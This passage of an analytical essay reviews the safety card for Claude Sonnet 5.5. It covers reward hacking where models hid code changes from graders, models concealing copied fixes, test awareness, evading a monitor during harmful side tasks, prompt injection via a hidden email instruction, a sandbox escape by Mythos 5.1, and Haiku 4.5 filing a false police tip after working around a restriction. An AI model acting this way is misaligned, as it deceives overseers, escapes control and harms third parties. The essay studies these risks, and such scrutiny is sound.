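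Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 stuck to its beliefs most often of the three models, followed by Sonnet 5.5 and then Opus 5.5. This is almost the reverse of their order in the simulated sessions, where Opus 5.5 did best on most behaviors. Both 5.5 models did worse than Sonnet 5, so the new family's training may have made its models more willing to go along with what they are told, though two models are too few to establish this.

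The audit and MASK can give different results because they put the model in different situations. MASK pressures the model to lie, while in many of the audit's simulated sessions nobody asks it to. The MASK result is therefore more relevant to, for example, a business that gives Claude a sales script and wants to know whether it will tell customers something untrue. The simulated sessions are closer to ordinary conversations and office work.

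**Using an available answer.** Anthropic gave the model programming tasks whose answers it could access from its computer, for example by finding the fix in a newer version of the software. It then measured how often the model used that answer without telling the user. Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Sonnet 5 and slightly less often than Opus 5.5.

Copying an existing fix is often sensible. The test counts only cases where the model doesn't mention that it copied one. A user who believes the model worked out the solution may trust it too much on the next problem, when there is no fix to copy. They may also miss the simpler option of updating the software.

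**Admitting hidden changes.** In training, Anthropic sometimes caught Claude passing an exercise by altering code and hiding the change from the automatic grader. For this test, Anthropic gave the model records of those sessions and asked it to summarize the work, without asking directly about the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time, about as often as Opus 5.5 and more often than the other Claude models tested.

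The remaining summaries, about one in 26, did not mention the changes. Every session in the test already contained them, so the result measures how often Sonnet 5.5 discloses cheating but not how often it cheats. The high score is still valuable because people who delegate long tasks to an agent often read only its summary.

### Why the alignment risk rating is low rather than very low

Anthropic rates the alignment risk from Sonnet 5.5 as low. The rating concerns catastrophic risk, so a model with a low rating can still mislead its users fairly often. The rating depends on how well the model behaves, what it could do if it acted against its developer's intentions, and whether anyone would notice. Anthropic therefore tested whether Sonnet 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching it. The model almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning.

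In June, Anthropic rated the risk from Sonnet 5 as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, it rated the risk from Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. So Anthropic already thought the risk was rising within the "very low" category before it changed the category.

Anthropic changed the rating in the August 2026 Risk Report, citing "increased uncertainty" after newly disclosed incidents involving its models' behavior during cybersecurity tests. It gave the new rating to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and later to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

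The higher rating therefore does not indicate that Sonnet 5.5 is more dangerous than Sonnet 5. Anthropic became less sure of its judgment about all its models, and would presumably have rated Sonnet 5 "low" too if it had assessed it in September. The rating is also too coarse to distinguish the recent models. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same rating, although Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model up to then and Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on most kinds of misleading behavior.

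Anthropic had audited its models before those incidents, yet the incidents surprised it enough to revise its estimate, so either the earlier tests missed something or the company gave their good results too much weight. It has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents to its alignment testing for Opus 5.5, and said that the testing "still has limits". An impossible task is a good test of honesty because the model can only admit failure, fake a result or break a rule to get one.

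Anthropic doesn't mention these additions in the introduction to its launch post for Sonnet 5.5, which came out six days later, though it would have had little reason to drop them for that model.

### Awareness of being tested

An audit is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual.

Test awareness was already a concern with Sonnet 5, whose written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than that of earlier models. Anthropic also examined the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it, and found that they largely distinguished tests from real use. A model can therefore recognize that it is being tested without writing anything about it. Anthropic found that this awareness had only modest effects on behavior so far, but considered the trend worth watching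 closely.

In the Hub's summary for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports no result on test awareness. This gap matters more than most because test awareness can undermine comparisons between models, which are the audit's main strength. If two models recognize tests equally often, both will look better than they are, though their order will probably still be right. But if Sonnet 5.5 recognizes tests more often than Sonnet 5, some of its improvement may not appear outside tests.

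Sonnet 5.5 is much more capable than Sonnet 5, so it is probably better at noticing that a scenario is artificial. Researchers can check whether noticing this changes a model's behavior by suppressing the internal signal that marks a situation as a test and seeing whether the model then behaves worse. A short account of such a check on Sonnet 5.5 would increase confidence in its alignment results more than several extra pages of scores would.

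### AI graders and a developer testing its own model

Most of these results depend on one AI model's judgment of another, often a related one. Anthropic used another Claude model to grade the political test. A grader trained in a similar way may share the faults it is meant to find. If Claude models tend to treat a certain kind of flattery as ordinary politeness, a Claude grader will probably miss it. People can check a sample of the grades, but they will mostly catch clear errors rather than a slight, consistent bias.

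The tests with a fixed right answer are less exposed to this problem, so the 96.2% figure is among the most reliable results. It is usually easy to check whether a model answered a factual question correctly or whether a summary mentions a particular code change. Judging whether an answer was too cautious is much harder, so the finding on evasiveness is among the least certain.

The number of sessions also limits what the audit can detect. A behavior that occurs in one session in 10,000 has about a 34% chance of appearing at least once in 4,100 sessions, so the audit would probably miss it. In a service with a million sessions a day, the same behavior would occur about 100 times daily. Well-designed scenarios improve the odds of detection by making misconduct more likely, but only the kinds of misconduct that their designers thought of.

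Evidence from real use can fill some of this gap. In the Sonnet 5 card, reports from pilot use and a review of training data came before the audit, which was section 6.4. In the Sonnet 5.5 card, the results on misleading users are in section 6.2.3, which is too early for both of those sections to come before them. Anthropic may have moved, merged or cut the two sections, and may have reorganized its other recent cards the same way. If it cut them, the alignment section relies more on simulations than Sonnet 5's did.

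Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It trains the model, writes the scenarios, sets up the grader and decides what to publish. Even with the best intentions, a company that uses the same audit for successive models will tend to fix the faults that the audit measures, so its scores can improve faster than behavior in general. The published results do not look selected to flatter the model, though, since Anthropic disclosed that Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5 on MASK, gave more wrong answers to factual questions and remained evasive on sensitive topics.

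Outside testers would be the best check, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, used some for its flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment evaluations by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. OpenAI also forecast how the model might misbehave by simulating its deployment on traffic from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Such a simulation starts from real work that people gave a model, so it should be harder to recognize as a test than an invented scenario.

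GPT-6 Astra is a leading model, so Opus 5.5, which outsiders also tested, is the fairer comparison. But outside alignment tests are especially useful for the less capable models in a range, since nobody can infer their behavior from the leading model's. Now that Sonnet 5.5 is public, an outside group could run a few hundred of its own scenarios on it without Anthropic's help, grade the results with another company's model, and see whether the ranking of the Claude models stays the same.

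### Model welfare

Model welfare concerns whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally. The Hub has no welfare results for Sonnet 5.5, so the latest detailed findings for a Sonnet model are for Sonnet 5. Anthropic described Sonnet 5's attitude toward its circumstances as roughly neutral and similar to that of other recent models. Its apparent mood during training and use was also roughly neutral.

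Sonnet 5 was more willing than any earlier Claude model to be less helpful in exchange for changes meant to improve its own welfare. It was also the first to show no aversion to tasks that a user presented coldly or with contempt, and the first to criticize a rule in its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. That rule requires Claude to obey certain absolute prohibitions even when it considers them unethical.

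These findings matter for alignment as well as welfare. A model that disagrees with a rule may follow it anyway, and Anthropic did not report that Sonnet 5 broke this one. A developer would still want to know whether the disagreement is stronger in Sonnet 5.5, and whether that model is more willing to give up helpfulness for its own benefit. Only a new assessment could answer those questions.

A welfare assessment of Sonnet 5.5 wouldn't have to take much work. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic used automated interviews and looked for signs of welfare in the behavioral audit sessions. It also ran that audit on Sonnet 5.5, so it already has much of the material it would need.

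## Misuse, attacks on agents and cybersecurity

Sonnet 5.5 refuses most harmful tasks, but in tests without Anthropic's extra protections, it failed to refuse about one in seven harmful coding requests and one in five harmful computer tasks. Filters have to stop much of the remaining misuse. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 stricter cyber filters than any earlier Sonnet because its cybersecurity skills are comparable to those of Opus 5. In the Transparency Hub, Anthropic gives less information about harmful conversations and attacks that take over an agent.

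### Harmful requests in conversation

Anthropic normally uses two kinds of test to see how a model handles harmful requests. In a single-turn test, the model receives one request and gives one reply. In a multi-turn test, another AI model plays a user who tries over several messages to get the tested model to break the rules. The multi-turn test is closer to how a determined person behaves, and it can catch a model that refuses a blunt request but gives in gradually. Anthropic also sends harmless requests on sensitive topics, because a model could get a perfect score on the harmful ones by refusing everything.

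Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on all of these tests, and then on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. The Hub's summary for Sonnet 5.5 has no scores for any of them. Results for other recent models give some idea of what to expect, but they can't replace Sonnet 5.5's own.

Longer conversations about elections exposed failures in Haiku 5.5 that single requests did not. Anthropic reports that the model responded safely to all 300 harmful single requests and refused only one of the 300 legitimate ones. It behaved appropriately throughout 99% of longer conversations on the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, and 98% of those on claude.ai. The corresponding figures for Haiku 4.5 were 93% and 87%.

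The closest published result on user wellbeing is from Opus 5.5's test on disordered eating. Anthropic sent the model risky requests, such as asking for calorie targets below safe levels or ways to hide how little someone eats. On the API, 95.64% of Opus 5.5's replies to these requests were harmless, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 refused none of the harmless questions about nutrition, body image or recovery.

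Results like these also depend on where people use the model. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but the safety instructions on claude.ai improved its replies both to single requests and in longer conversations. If Sonnet 5.5 responds to such instructions in the same way, it is safer on claude.ai than in an app whose developer wrote no safety instructions.

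### Political even-handedness

Anthropic has published much more about how Sonnet 5.5 handles politics. A model that makes a strong case for one party and a weak one for the other could influence many users without their noticing. Anthropic tests for this with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair ask for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. For example, one might ask about healthcare policy from a Democratic point of view and the other from a Republican one.

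Another Claude model then checks whether the two answers have similar depth and quality, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. It also checks whether they acknowledge other points of view and whether the tested model refused to answer. Anthropic runs the test on the API with no added instructions, and again with the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude follows on claude.ai.

| Measure | Setting | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
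|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | API | 97.9% | 86.2% |
| Even-handedness | claude.ai | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Acknowledging other views | API | 41.4% | 45.7% |
| Acknowledging other views | claude.ai | 60.2% | 52.9% |

The biggest improvement is on the API, where the number of uneven pairs fell from about 186 to about 28. Sonnet 5 was much more even-handed with claude.ai's instructions than without them, but Sonnet 5.5 is almost as even-handed without them. This mostly helps people who use Claude through other companies' products, since many developers won't think to add instructions about politics.

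Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other views less often than Sonnet 5 on the API but more often on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. Sonnet 5.5 scored 19 points higher on claude.ai than on the API, while Sonnet 5 scored only 7 points higher, so the newer model seems to respond more strongly to that instruction.

A low score on this measure is not always a fault, because someone who asks for a campaign speech probably doesn't want the other party's arguments in it. But a user who asks for an explanation of a policy may get a one-sided picture, and the overall score doesn't separate the two cases.

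The even-handedness score compares the two answers in a pair with each other, so a model can score well by giving both sides equally misleading answers. The healthcare example also follows the American party divide, and a model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike may not be as fair in a country whose parties disagree about other things.

### Harmful tasks for agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can carry out a harmful plan as well as describe one. Anthropic tests this kind of misuse in two settings. In the first, the model works in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It receives 61 cyber-related requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive requests that the rules allow, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic runs each request ten times.

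In the second setting, the model controls a computer in an isolated environment and receives 112 harmful tasks. The tasks involve spying on people or collecting their data without permission, creating and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. The table shows how often each model refused, according to Anthropic.

| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
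|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |

Sonnet 5.5's lead over Opus 5.5 on the coding requests is small. Across 610 runs of 61 requests, Sonnet 5.5 failed to refuse about 90 times and Opus 5.5 about 116 times. Three requests that Sonnet 5.5 always refused and Opus 5.5 never refused would be more than enough to produce that difference, so a different set of requests could easily reverse the order. Both models are clearly better than Haiku 4.5, and Mythos 5.1's lead on the computer tasks is also fairly large.

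An average also doesn't show how easily a persistent user could succeed. Sonnet 5.5 might fail to refuse the same nine requests every time and refuse all the others, which would leave Anthropic a few specific gaps to fix. Or it might have a 14.8% chance of failing to refuse each request each time, so a user who tried one request ten times would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic ran each request ten times, so it has the data to tell which case is closer to the truth.

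It is also unclear how much legitimate security work Sonnet 5.5 refuses. Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of the permitted requests, but Anthropic gives no such figure for Sonnet 5.5 in the Hub's text. A model that refuses more malicious requests can also refuse more legitimate ones. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, in Anthropic's tests for the Opus 5.5 system card, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and borderline security tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious ones least often.

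Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so the figures overstate how often misuse would succeed in practice. The cyber filters should stop some of the coding requests that the model doesn't refuse. They probably help less with the computer tasks, because stalking someone or flooding a website with fake reviews doesn't require hacking.

Influence campaigns are a third kind of agent misuse. Anthropic tests how well a version of the model with reduced safety training can plan and run a covert campaign against simulated targets. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Anthropic's "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold", but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and fooling simulated people is not the same as fooling real ones. Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5.1. In the Hub, Anthropic gives no result for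 Sonnet 5.5, whose low price would make it attractive for a campaign that needs a great many messages.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the user is the victim. Suppose someone asks an agent to list the unpaid bills in their inbox. In one email, an attacker has hidden an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address, written in white text on a white background. The user can't see the instruction, but the agent reads it. A robust agent treats it as part of the email's content and carries on with the list, while a vulnerable one forwards the statements.

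Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't fully solve this problem, because the hidden instruction can look harmless. For example, it might ask the agent to forward a bank statement, which people often do for good reasons. The agent has to notice who is giving the instruction as well as what it asks for.

Sending another email takes an attacker almost no effort, and only one attempt needs to succeed, so a model that looks safe after one attempt can still be quite vulnerable to repeated ones. Anthropic therefore reports how often attackers succeed within 1, 10 and 15 attempts on the benchmark from Gray Swan and the two governments' testing institutes. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 10% of the time within 10 attempts and about 14% within 15. With a 5% chance per attempt, the attacker would succeed about 54% of the time within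 15 attempts.

In the Hub's text, Anthropic gives no prompt injection figure for Sonnet 5.5, but it does give results for the Haiku models. Overall, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, down from 83.2% against Haiku 4.5. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness is in operating a computer through its screen, since attackers succeeded only 0.2% of the time in coding and 4.0% when the model used software tools.

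Haiku 5.5 did even better in a separate Anthropic test, where fewer than one in 1,000 attempts by an automated attacker succeeded. Against Haiku 4.5, the same attacker succeeded in 58% of attempts on coding tasks and 19% on computer tasks.

The two tests' results seem to conflict on how safe Haiku 5.5 is when it operates a computer, partly because one test counts single attempts and the other counts success within 15. But even if the 15 attempts were independent, the benchmark's 24.4% attack success rate on computer tasks would imply a nearly 2% chance of success per attempt, about 20 times the rate in the other test. Gray Swan trained the other test's automated attacker against earlier Claude models, so it may rely on weaknesses that Anthropic has since fixed. If so, the benchmark is the better guide to what a new attacker could achieve.

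Sonnet 5.5's rate may not fall between Haiku 5.5's 7.1% and Opus 5.5's 1.0%, because safety doesn't always follow the order of the model classes. Haiku 5.5, for example, refused more harmful computer tasks than either of the larger 5.5 models. Sonnet 5 was much more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6, which is a good sign for Sonnet 5.5 but doesn't establish how robust it is. A business that lets Sonnet 5.5 operate a computer should still make it ask before it sends messages or spends money.

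### Cyber ability

Anthropic judges Sonnet 5.5's cybersecurity skills to be comparable to Opus 5's, a large improvement for the Sonnet class in three months. In Anthropic's June test of whether models could develop a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to attack a system), Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.0% of the time. Sonnet 5 was also far weaker at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced.

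Sonnet 5.5's general ability is close to Opus 5.5's, but that was not a reliable guide to its cyber ability. Opus 5.5 matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the Opus 5.5 system card, and Mythos 5.1 does much better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the Mythos 5.1 system card. A model at Opus 5's level is therefore probably well behind Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks.

Anthropic makes the comparison with Opus 5 in the introduction to its launch post but gives no scores there. For Mythos 5.1, it reported results on four tests of cyber ability, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The same four scores for Sonnet 5.5 would take a few lines and show whether "comparable" means slightly better or slightly worse.

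Cyber skill also matters when no user has bad intentions, because an agent can use it to get around an obstacle. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed-off environment it was working in, to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The Mythos 5.1 card also has a section on whether the model attempts cyberattacks beyond the scope of its task. A similar check would be useful for Sonnet 5.5, which has skills that Sonnet 5 lacked.

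### Cyber filters and the fallback to Sonnet 5

Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5 is the first Sonnet to come with cyber filters and a fallback similar to those on its strongest models. Sonnet 5 also had filters that blocked dangerous uses in real time, but they were less strict because Anthropic considered that model's overall cyber risk low.

| Model | Cyber ability | Cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Far below Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | The same filters as Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
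| Opus 5 | Below Mythos 5.1 on almost all tests | Block most of what Fable 5's filters block |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Comparable to Opus 5 | Similar to those on the most capable models, with Sonnet 5 as the fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | At or above Mythos 5.1 on all reported tests | The same rules as Opus 5, with a temporarily wider safety margin |

The filters for Opus 5 let the model look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the finished programs that computers run, according to a passage from Anthropic's Opus 5 card quoted by thezvi. Programmers need to find bugs in their own source code before they release it. An attacker often has only the finished program, so searching binaries is more commonly a step in an attack, though Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes have innocent reasons to search them. Sonnet 5.5 probably follows similar rules,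 given its similar ability.

When the filters flag a higher-risk cyber request to Sonnet 5.5, Sonnet 5 answers instead and the user can see the switch, according to Constantin. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5, using Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports that Fable 5 fell back in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that the filters sometimes flagged harmless requests.

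A fallback makes such mistakes less harmful, which matters because most flagged requests may be innocent. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. If the filter blocked them all, those 10,000 innocent requests would go unanswered. With a fallback, a weaker model answers all the flagged requests, including the malicious ones, but that model could not build a working exploit in Anthropic's test.

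Showing the switch to the user also helps, because a developer who suddenly gets worse code can see why and rephrase the request or use another tool. If the switch were invisible, the developer might blame Sonnet 5.5 or rely on an answer they would otherwise have checked.

But the fallback works only when the filter detects a dangerous request, and an attacker can split a job into small pieces that each look ordinary. The fallback also means that people using Sonnet 5.5 are sometimes using Sonnet 5, which behaves differently. The full card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on how fallbacks affect the results of the alignment audit. For Sonnet 5.5, readers can at least read about the replacement model in Sonnet 5's full-length card.

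The most useful missing evidence is about jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic and outside testers tried to break the cyber filters on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Opus 5.5. If Sonnet 5.5 has the same filters as one of these larger models, much of that testing should apply to it. In the introduction to the launch post, Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5's safeguards only as "like" the others, so readers can't tell how much of the testing applies.

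### Protecting the model's reasoning

Sonnet 5.5 is also the first Sonnet with filters that block attempts to extract its reasoning. Claude models often think in writing before they answer, and other developers can use this text to train their own models. This technique, called distillation, lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. The copy may not have the original's safeguards, so distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

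A second protection covers reasoning that has already left Anthropic's systems. Software that runs an agent stores the model's reasoning in blocks, and some people publish records of an agent's work with the blocks still inside. In August, researchers decoded blocks from only 6,708 such records, with about 47 blocks per record. Besides the passwords and software keys, the blocks contained seven private keys, which can give access to secure systems. The people who published the records presumably didn't know that anyone could read the blocks.

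Constantin writes that Sonnet 5.5's reasoning is now tied to the account that produced it. Anthropic instead says in its developer documentation that it ties each block of reasoning to the model and the conversation. Both may be true, and either way a block copied from a public record should be much harder to use elsewhere. The protection also affects ordinary developers, since Anthropic lists it among five changes that can break software written for Sonnet 5.

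The filtering may also hinder outside researchers, who could learn from a model's reasoning whether it had recognized a test or planned to mislead a user. The filters can't easily distinguish these researchers from competitors who want training data.

### Strict safeguards on a non-frontier model

Anthropic based Sonnet 5.5's cyber safeguards on the model's cyber capabilities, and its overall rank had little bearing on the decision. Opus 5 also had strict cyber filters, though it was not Anthropic's most capable model at launch. Both cases show that "non-frontier" is a poor guide to how much protection a model needs, because a model can trail the company's best overall and still be good enough at hacking to need nearly the same filters.

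Anthropic also had to assess Sonnet 5.5 itself to choose the right level of filtering. If it had assumed the model was like the old Sonnet, it would have chosen filters that were too weak. Treating it like Opus 5.5 might have added that model's wider safety margin, which blocks more legitimate work.

Wide access is another reason for strict filters. Willison noted that Sonnet 5.5 made Anthropic's free service much more capable than ChatGPT's at the time. Many cybercriminals make money from large numbers of small attacks, so a cheap, fast model could be more useful to them than a slightly better one at twice the price. They can also open a new free account when Anthropic closes the old one.

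The case for the cyber filters still depends on Anthropic's judgment, and the company may have been cautious. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether Sonnet 5.5 is well above the level that warrants strict filters or only just reaches it. The filters against reasoning extraction are weaker evidence of danger, because Anthropic would have a commercial reason to protect a model nearly as capable as its best one even if the model were harmless.

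## Whether a shorter card is justified

Anthropic's wish to focus its testing on its most capable models is a good reason to do less expert testing for weapons risk on the others. It is a weaker reason for cutting the rest of the card. The argument behind it seems to need four premises:

1. Time for testing is limited.
2. The gravest new risks appear first in the most capable models.
3. Doing less work on other models frees time for the most capable ones.
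4. Readers lose little from a shorter card.

### Limited testing time

Few specialists can judge whether a model would help someone build a new weapon, and they can't start until Anthropic gives them a nearly finished model. Sonnet 5.5 came out six days after Opus 5.5, so the company was probably testing both at once.

Suppose Anthropic had 60 days of expert time, and each day spent testing Opus 5.5 had a 3% chance of exposing a particular dangerous ability. Spending all 60 days on Opus 5.5 would give an 84% chance of finding it. Splitting the time equally between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 would cut that to 60%. The 30 days spent on Sonnet 5.5 would add little if the weaker model was unlikely to have the ability.

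However, Anthropic sets its own release schedule and could release models less often if it is short of testing time. The newsletter writer Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, counts 42 days between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and 60 days between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A few more weeks between releases would allow more tests.

Delaying Sonnet 5.5 would also have had a drawback, because people would have kept using Sonnet 5, which did worse on most of the published alignment and honesty measures. A delay would have done little to reduce the most serious risks, since the stronger Opus 5.5 was already on sale.

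The shortage is mainly of people, though, and automated tests need few of them. Once Anthropic has built a test for Opus 5.5, running it on Sonnet 5.5 takes computing power and some staff time to check the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards under the name thezvi, made a similar point about the streamlined welfare assessment of Sonnet 5. He thought it made sense to do somewhat less for a model behind the frontier, but he asked why Anthropic hadn't done the whole assessment, since it seemed to need very few extra resources once the system was in place.

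### Where the gravest risks appear

Because a model's help is limited by its capabilities, the first Claude model that could replace a weapons specialist or a research team will probably be Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

The test of hidden side tasks fits this pattern. Anthropic reports that when the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Sonnet 5.5 completed harmful side tasks without being caught more often than Sonnet 5 but less often than Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. We would expect this order if the ability to evade a monitor grows with general ability.

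Mowshowitz argued along these lines when Sonnet 5 came out. The model did not advance the frontier, so he thought many of the questions he would normally ask about a new model were already answered. The tests for catastrophic risk mostly helped him place Sonnet 5 among models that Anthropic had already assessed, and he found the biology results too noisy to help much even with that. He accepted that a faster, cheaper model has advantages but thought they would be worrying only in a strange case.

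Cheap models reach the most people, however. Claude's free service runs on Sonnet 5.5, and Willison notes that ChatGPT's free service was using Luna 5.6, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Few people on these services will ask about weapons. They are much more likely to get a confident wrong answer, flattery or bad advice in a crisis, and with so many users, these failures add up.

The premise about grave risks does not justify publishing less about everyday ones. In the Sonnet 5 card, the section on catastrophic risk took up 18 of about 145 pages, so removing it would have shortened the card by only about an eighth. Much of the rest covers behavior, where a weaker model can easily do worse than a stronger one. Mowshowitz also limited his argument, writing that assessments of capabilities and welfare still mattered for Sonnet 5.

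Anthropic can still catch everyday faults after release, because it monitors its models in use and customers complain. This could justify a shorter card for faults that people notice, such as a deleted file, but monitoring and complaints are bad at catching flattery or a wrong answer that nobody checks.

### Whether a shorter document frees testers

Shortening a document saves testing time only if Anthropic also cuts tests, or if its testers spend much of their time writing. The writing takes some effort, and it continues after publication. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its card for Claude Opus 4.6 twice within a week. Among other changes, it corrected a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6% and made footnote capitalization consistent.

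But an engineer who no longer has to write up the political test can't do a biologist's work. Condensing the card probably freed few biologists, since Anthropic had already relied on automated weapons tests alone for Sonnet 5.

Anthropic has continued to do extra work on its strongest models since Opus 5.5. In November, the full card for Mythos 5.2 covered a METR report on that model's capabilities, according to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One would expect this if the condensed format were working, but Anthropic might have done the same work anyway.

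Anthropic also recently tested Opus 5 thoroughly, though it was not the company's most capable model. In July it reported five evaluations of the model's cyber skills, along with outside testing by the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic could show whether the new approach shifts effort to its strongest models by adding one line to each card with the number of expert hours spent on that release.

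### What readers lose

Even dedicated readers don't give every page of a system card equal attention. Mowshowitz wrote in November that he had reviewed so many cards that he now focuses on what is new. He left the welfare findings for Mythos 5.2 to the end of his post because they contained few surprises. He had shortened his review of the welfare section for Sonnet 5 for much the same reason that Anthropic had shortened the assessment.

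A shorter card might even inform more people. A small business choosing a model is more likely to finish a brief document than a 145-page one, and a serious weakness is easier to find when less text surrounds it.

Still, the full card for Sonnet 5 contained several findings that nobody could have worked out from the model's rank:

- **Training:** Anthropic disclosed that the second half of the training run had shown signs of being unhealthy, and that this might have affected some of the honesty results. Mowshowitz wanted to know what had gone wrong, which he could ask only because Anthropic had published the note.
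- **Web browsing:** Sonnet 5 resisted hidden instructions in web pages much better than earlier models. Mowshowitz thought this might make it a better choice than Mythos for some work.
- **Leading questions:** Interviewers could sway what Sonnet 5 said about its own situation more easily than they could with earlier models.

A condensed card has room for findings like these, but Anthropic has to recognize that they matter before it publishes the card. Some results become useful only later. When the next Sonnet comes out, readers will want Sonnet 5.5's scores for comparison, and after an accident, investigators may look through an old card for early signs of the problem.

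Outsiders also can't check results that Anthropic doesn't publish. Maier raised a related objection to the launch page for Opus 5.5. He called it a good document, clear and specific, but said nobody outside the company can check its answers, because Anthropic decides what customers can observe. He was not writing about the condensed card, and more pages of Anthropic's own figures would not fully meet his objection.

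Detail still helps, because someone who knows how Anthropic ran a test can repeat it on the public model or spot a mistake in the method. It also gives critics specific claims to dispute, as Mowshowitz did in a section of his review of the full Mythos 5.2 card titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

An appendix would avoid most of the loss from shortening the card. Anthropic could list every automated score in a table, with sample sizes and margins of error but no commentary. The main document would stay short, and the testers would have little extra work because they already have the numbers.

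### Who decides which models get a shorter card

Anthropic decides which of its models are non-frontier, and a company in a hurry has a reason to rank a model lower than it deserves. Companies usually have a marketing reason not to, since customers like to buy the best model. That reason is weak for Sonnet 5.5, because Anthropic sells it as a cheaper complement to Opus 5.5 and loses little by calling it non-frontier.

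The word "frontier" already limits at least one of Anthropic's other commitments. In one of the February corrections to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". This restored the commitment's original wording and did not weaken it. But although Sonnet 5.5 is very probably more capable than Opus 4.5, the commitment doesn't cover it if "frontier" has the meaning that Anthropic gives it now.

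In Anthropic's defense, somebody has to decide before release whether a model gets a condensed card, and at that point only the developer knows enough about the model. But the third party that reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures could also check afterwards which models got condensed cards and why.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, shows the uses and limits of a fuller card. In July 2026, during Anthropic's testing or internal use, the model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

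Anthropic disclosed such cases that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

The incident is a good argument against judging risk by capability alone. Filling in a web form takes almost no skill, and Haiku 4.5 was one of the least capable models Anthropic still offered. But a single case can't show whether small models do this more often than large ones. A false tip is also much less serious than the catastrophes Anthropic wants its experts to concentrate on, so the incident doesn't refute the premise about where the gravest risks appear.

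A fuller card could have helped if it had reported a relevant test. Before release, Anthropic could have put Haiku 4.5 on simulated websites with forms for contacting the authorities and published how often it submitted something false. If the rate was high, staff and customers would have known to keep the model away from live sites or make it ask before submitting anything. But someone would have had to think of that test, and a longer card without it would have made no difference.

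Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before the incident, so no launch card could have recorded it. Cutting the model off from the internet or alerting someone to the tip sooner would have required containment and monitoring, not a card. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic could use its cards to tell people about such incidents afterwards. In February, it added links in the Opus 4.6 card to a sabotage risk report it had published that day. It could add a similar link in the Haiku 4.5 card. It could also turn the police form into a simulated test, as it has done with other real incidents, and run it on every new model, including those with condensed cards.

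### How OpenAI and Google document smaller models

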